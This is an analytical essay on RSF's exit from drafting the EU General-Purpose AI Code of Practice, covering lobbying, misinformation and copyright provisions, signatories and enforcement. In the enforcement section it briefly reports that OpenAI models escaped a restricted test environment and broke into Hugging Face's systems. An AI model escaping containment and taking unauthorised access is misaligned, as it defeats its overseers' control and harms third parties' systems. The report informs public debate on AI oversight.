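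The final wording closes most of these gaps. Samwald and colleagues define harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", targeting either a large part of the public or a few people with important decisions to make. The methods can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The definition doesn't require proof that a voter changed a decision, and the entry mentions harm to democratic processes. Companies still choose their scenarios, but a company that left out elections would have trouble calling its choice appropriate.

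Both versions therefore required companies to assess the risk of manipulation. Even in April 2025, Bruttin's complaint that the code had no concrete provision to protect access to reliable information was too sweeping when applied to this kind of propaganda.

It is less clear whether the entry covers chatbots that cite Kremlin outlets, as some did in audits by RSF and others. Networks that publish articles for chatbots to find are trying to distort beliefs on a large scale, and a chatbot that repeats the articles helps them. But the entry focuses on a model's ability to persuade, deceive and target people, and here the model only passes on what it found. A company could reasonably argue that this isn't manipulation by its model, though the AI Office would have grounds to disagree.

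### False news that nobody intended

A model behind a popular chatbot could mix up two articles about a court ruling and give millions of people the wrong verdict without anyone intending to deceive them.

Under the third draft, a model garbling the news fell under "false content" on the optional list. It did not count as harmful manipulation, because nobody was targeting anyone. The provider had to select the risk only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities, so in practice the provider could avoid an assessment by arguing that small models garble the news too.

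Under the final code, the provider must at least consider the problem. The examples it has to draw on include false content and freedom of information, misinformation is a recognised source of risk, and a risk that grows with a model's reach is more likely to count as systemic. But the same capability condition then applies. If "specific" is read strictly, the provider can drop the risk without running any tests. On the looser reading, it must fully assess the risk if advanced models make the harm much worse and the other conditions are met. Harmful manipulation doesn't cover the problem, because an accident is not "strategic".

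RSF was therefore largely right about the third draft on the harm for which it had the best evidence, and the final code only partly addresses its complaint. The first draft would have addressed more of it by requiring signatories to treat large-scale misinformation that threatened democratic values as a systemic risk, without a separate capability test. The chairs removed that wording in December 2024.

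## Industry influence, and whether to stay or leave

The most detailed evidence for RSF's second charge, that the technology industry had too much influence, came out four weeks after RSF left. On 30 April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation based on interviews with insiders and confidential lobby papers. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying, so they are not neutral, and some of the interviewees in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* are anonymous. But the central finding, that model providers had their own workshops with the chairs, matches what the AI Office had announced.

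### Who could speak to the chairs

The AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations. It invited just over 30 of them to the provider workshops, and 15 of those were US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. It also invited European developers such as Mistral AI.

The other 350 or so organisations, which included rights groups, academics and smaller firms, took part through working group meetings and plenaries. They submitted questions beforehand on Slido, an online platform where other participants could vote for them. The AI Office normally took the ten most popular, though interviewees said it sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants couldn't unmute themselves or post comments during a meeting, and Dinah van der Geest of ARTICLE 19 said they could only react to speakers with emojis. Participants could apply to speak, but the deadline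 sometimes passed before they had seen the document they wanted to speak about.

A system of votes favours participants who can organise, but many didn't know who else was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of participants and never got one. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

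Interviewees told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants did not receive the promised minutes of the provider workshops. In December 2025, the researcher Mateus Carvalho asked the Commission for documents on the drafting through AsktheEU, a website for such requests. His correspondence there mentions five sets of workshop minutes, so some do exist. The Commission took about two months to answer him substantively, and then asked him to limit his request to 15 documents.

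Civil society groups had long asked for their own workshop, and they got one after the third draft. Van der Geest said the organisers told them there that only minor changes were still possible.

### The case for the procedure

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Developers were outnumbered, since fewer than one in ten of the participating organisations were on the list for the provider workshops. But the chairs wrote the text and participants did not vote on it, so being able to question and persuade the chairs directly mattered more than numbers.

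A better defence came from Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain, who said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise. The AI Office let civil society take part, which the AI Act did not require, and gave providers direct access in return. The chairs also needed to know what developers could test and measure. That justifies holding the workshops, but not failing to tell everyone else what the companies said in them.

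The Commission denied any imbalance. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as saying that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels". This is true of the plenaries and written comments, but not of the provider workshops, which the AI Office had openly reserved for one group. The Office did not answer the investigators' questions before they published.

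Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that parts of civil society praised the drafting process as inclusive, but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required a barrier. Many groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process. The third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice, which made planning harder.

Participation seems to have fallen as the drafting went on. According to Carvalho's correspondence, participants submitted about 229 general feedback forms on the second draft and 158 on the third. For the working group on identifying risks, the number fell from 150 to 107. Participants had eight fewer days to comment on the third draft, so the drop isn't necessarily a sign of disillusionment. But other participants may have been dropping out without announcing it around the time RSF publicly withdrew.

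### Whether access changed the text

The investigators' best evidence that unequal access affected the code concerns discrimination. In papers they sent to member states, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move to the optional list. The chairs moved it there in the third draft.

The identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated, perhaps through a trade association. It doesn't show that they persuaded the chairs, who had their own legal reason for shortening the list. The papers went to governments, so if the argument reached the chairs, it must have done so by another route. The companies could have made it in the workshops, which is one reason the missing minutes matter.

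The evidence of industry influence is weaker on RSF's subject. The chairs removed misinformation and trust in the media from the mandatory list in the second draft, in December 2024. Google's and Microsoft's papers respond to that draft, so they can't explain the change. Providers had met the chairs in October and could comment on the first draft in November, so they may have asked for the change earlier, but none of the published evidence shows that they did.

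In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) allege something more serious, that in the last months of drafting a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and saw the latest version of the text when nobody else could. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, which lends the claim some weight, but the article is an opinion piece and doesn't document it. If the claim is right, the companies still may not have got everything they wanted, since the final code was stricter than the third draft on manipulation and fundamental rights.

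The industry also had leverage outside private meetings because it could refuse to sign the code, and civil society groups had no comparable leverage. Google had cast doubt on its participation, and Meta had threatened to stay out. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" without the companies and that the drafters would therefore concede enough to get them to sign. The US government added to the pressure in April 2025 by sending the Commission a letter opposing the code.

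This makes RSF's charge plausible even without proof that a lobbyist changed a particular line. The chairs had said they wanted to make compliance easy. But it also means equal access to meetings would have solved only part of the problem.

### Copyright as a second test

Copyright is a useful comparison because the companies objected to specific measures and the next draft changed them. It also matters to the press because AI companies train on its articles. A non-profit representative involved in the drafting said the industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

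In their lobby papers, Google and Microsoft complained that the measures in the second draft would "reverse the burden of proof", because companies would have to show that they had respected copyright. The table shows three of the measures from the second draft through to the final code.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets from third parties | Carry out copyright due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | No separate measure |
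| Infringing use or output | Prohibit infringing uses of the model | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output | Use proportionate technical safeguards against infringing output, and prohibit infringing uses in the terms of use |
| Lawful access to works | Ensure lawful access to protected content | Many ways of collecting data fall outside the rules | When crawling the web, do not bypass paywalls or use sites that authorities recognise as persistent pirates |

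The companies did well on datasets at every stage. A developer that buys or downloads texts that someone else gathered no longer has a specific commitment to check them. The chairs made concessions on output in the third draft and reversed some of them in the final code, whose wording is firmer than "reasonable efforts".

The campaign group Open Future had warned that the third draft did not cover downloads of pirated books. The final rule on lawful access is about crawling the web, so it doesn't clearly cover them either. Meta had already trained its Llama 3 model on LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books.

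Authors objected to the procedure as well as the text. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) called the process "flawed and AI-industry favoring". Pfister Fetz said companies had used authors' works without asking, "and now we have to prove they used it". Nina George, the council's honorary president, wanted AI companies to publish the title of every protected work they had used. Without that list, she argued, authors can't complain or check whether a company has respected their refusal.

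The final code does not require a list of titles, partly because the AI Act requires only a summary. News publishers face the same difficulty as authors. The code helps with the right to refuse, which RSF demanded for publishers in 2024, because signatories commit to following instructions such as robots.txt, a file listing the parts of a website that crawlers should avoid. It offers little on disclosure or payment, which RSF also demanded.

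The copyright drafts therefore support RSF's charge better than the risk lists do. The chairs weakened the measures that the companies had objected to in writing. But the chairs also heard from authors and publishers, and the companies lost some of their gains in the final code.

### The complaint about the consultants

In July 2024, Bertuzzi (2024) reported in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* that the AI Office would have external consultants manage the drafting. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

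All three had ties to companies that the code would cover:

- Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code.
- Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024.
- CEPS had Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members, who pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year.

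Insiders said the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and handled communication with participants. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Summarising is the most sensitive of these tasks, because a summary of hundreds of comments can make an objection look marginal or widespread. Nobody has produced evidence that the consultants slanted a summary.

On 4 June 2025, the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a vested commercial interest, Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They also said the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

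The complaint was not certain to succeed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that industry ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement could still be problematic from a democratic point of view.

The European Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint, and its *Annual Report 2025* does not list it among the key cases. The Ombudsman did take up two related matters, though neither settles whether the consultants had a conflict of interest. One is an inquiry into whether the Commission ensures transparency and a balance of interests in the writing of harmonised standards for AI. The other is a complaint by a member of the European Parliament about possible discrepancies between the Act and the code, described in the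 Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

### The choice between leaving and staying

Other civil society groups shared many of RSF's complaints but stayed. One of their representatives told Corporate Europe Observatory that by taking part they let the Commission "rubber stamp" the result, but that if they left, "the bare minimums" might fall further.

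RSF gave up little by leaving when it did, because the last round of written comments was over and the chairs were about to finish the text in private. A public exit at that point could attract attention that another comment could not. If RSF had left after the first draft, it would have lost two rounds of comments, including the one in which it could object to the removal of misinformation.

Reporters Without Borders' exit did little to weaken the code's standing. The Commission still presents the code as the work of independent experts "in a multi-stakeholder process". The group was one of nearly 400 organisations, so the Commission could easily continue without it. A joint walkout by the main rights groups would have been harder to ignore, but it would also have left companies as the chief voices in the final weeks of drafting.

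The minimum did not fall after RSF left and, on public information, the final code was somewhat stronger than the draft RSF had rejected. The groups that stayed can claim some credit, and van der Geest's account suggests they achieved more than the organisers had led them to expect. But the eight negotiators who wrote to Virkkunen had more political weight than any participant, and they applied pressure from outside the process, as RSF could also do after leaving. RSF's exit may even have helped, though there is no evidence that the chairs changed anything because of it.

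The result doesn't show that RSF chose badly, but it isn't a good argument for everyone to leave. Leaving was less risky for RSF partly because ARTICLE 19 and others with similar concerns stayed.

### Who signed

Some 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now has 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Three of the four assistants in the EBU's study of news answers come from companies that signed the whole code. Perplexity and the Chinese developer DeepSeek are not on the list.

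Meta confirmed in July 2025 that it would not sign the code, saying that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Months earlier, a Meta lobby paper had called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The chairs then softened several measures that the industry had attacked, but Meta still refused to sign. Nemitz and Oueslati point out that Meta had announced its position in February, long before there was a final text.

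xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. The company supported the safety chapter but called the copyright provisions overreach. Its choice suggests that the rules on systemic risk, where RSF had wanted stricter duties, were not the hardest part for a reluctant company to accept. The chairs may have had room to ask for more there without losing signatures, although one company's decision can't prove it.

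Reactions to the finished code depended on what people wanted from it. Chatham House argued that it could play a "vital role" in global governance, particularly for models with systemic risk. That is compatible with RSF's criticism, because a code can help with cyberattacks and loss of control and still do little about false news.

### Enforcement in 2026

The signatories have continued to meet the AI Office since the drafting ended. In January 2026 they set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs, to help them apply the code consistently. There they can regularly discuss what the code's commitments mean in practice, including how to decide which risks are systemic.

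Civil society also has a channel, the AI Act's advisory forum, which has a broader remit. In November 2026 the forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs, to represent non-commercial members, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). CDT Europe had been among the public critics of the third draft, but that has not kept it out of later work on the Act.

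Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. It also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

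The cases that have drawn attention so far are about security. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Brando Benifei, one of the negotiators who had opposed the third draft, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. By November, the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent incidents, including how the companies had changed their risk assessments. The Commission does not appear to have fined either company, or to have opened a case about false news under the AI Act.

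The AI Office may lack the staff to check providers' claims for some time. Its safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). In November, three think tanks wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for more capacity to check. Limited checking is a particular problem for RSF's concerns, because each company decides for itself whether false news counts as a systemic risk.

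The Digital Services Act may now offer a more direct route. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the act, so OpenAI must assess the risks of the service as well as the model. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank interface, considers the act the main framework for addressing ChatGPT's effects on fundamental rights and elections. She recommends that the act's enforcers and the AI Office connect their risk assessments, since neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act can replace the other.

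RSF can also go to the AI Office directly, even though it withdrew from the drafting. The Office has opened a complaint tool that any person or organisation can use to report a suspected breach, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.
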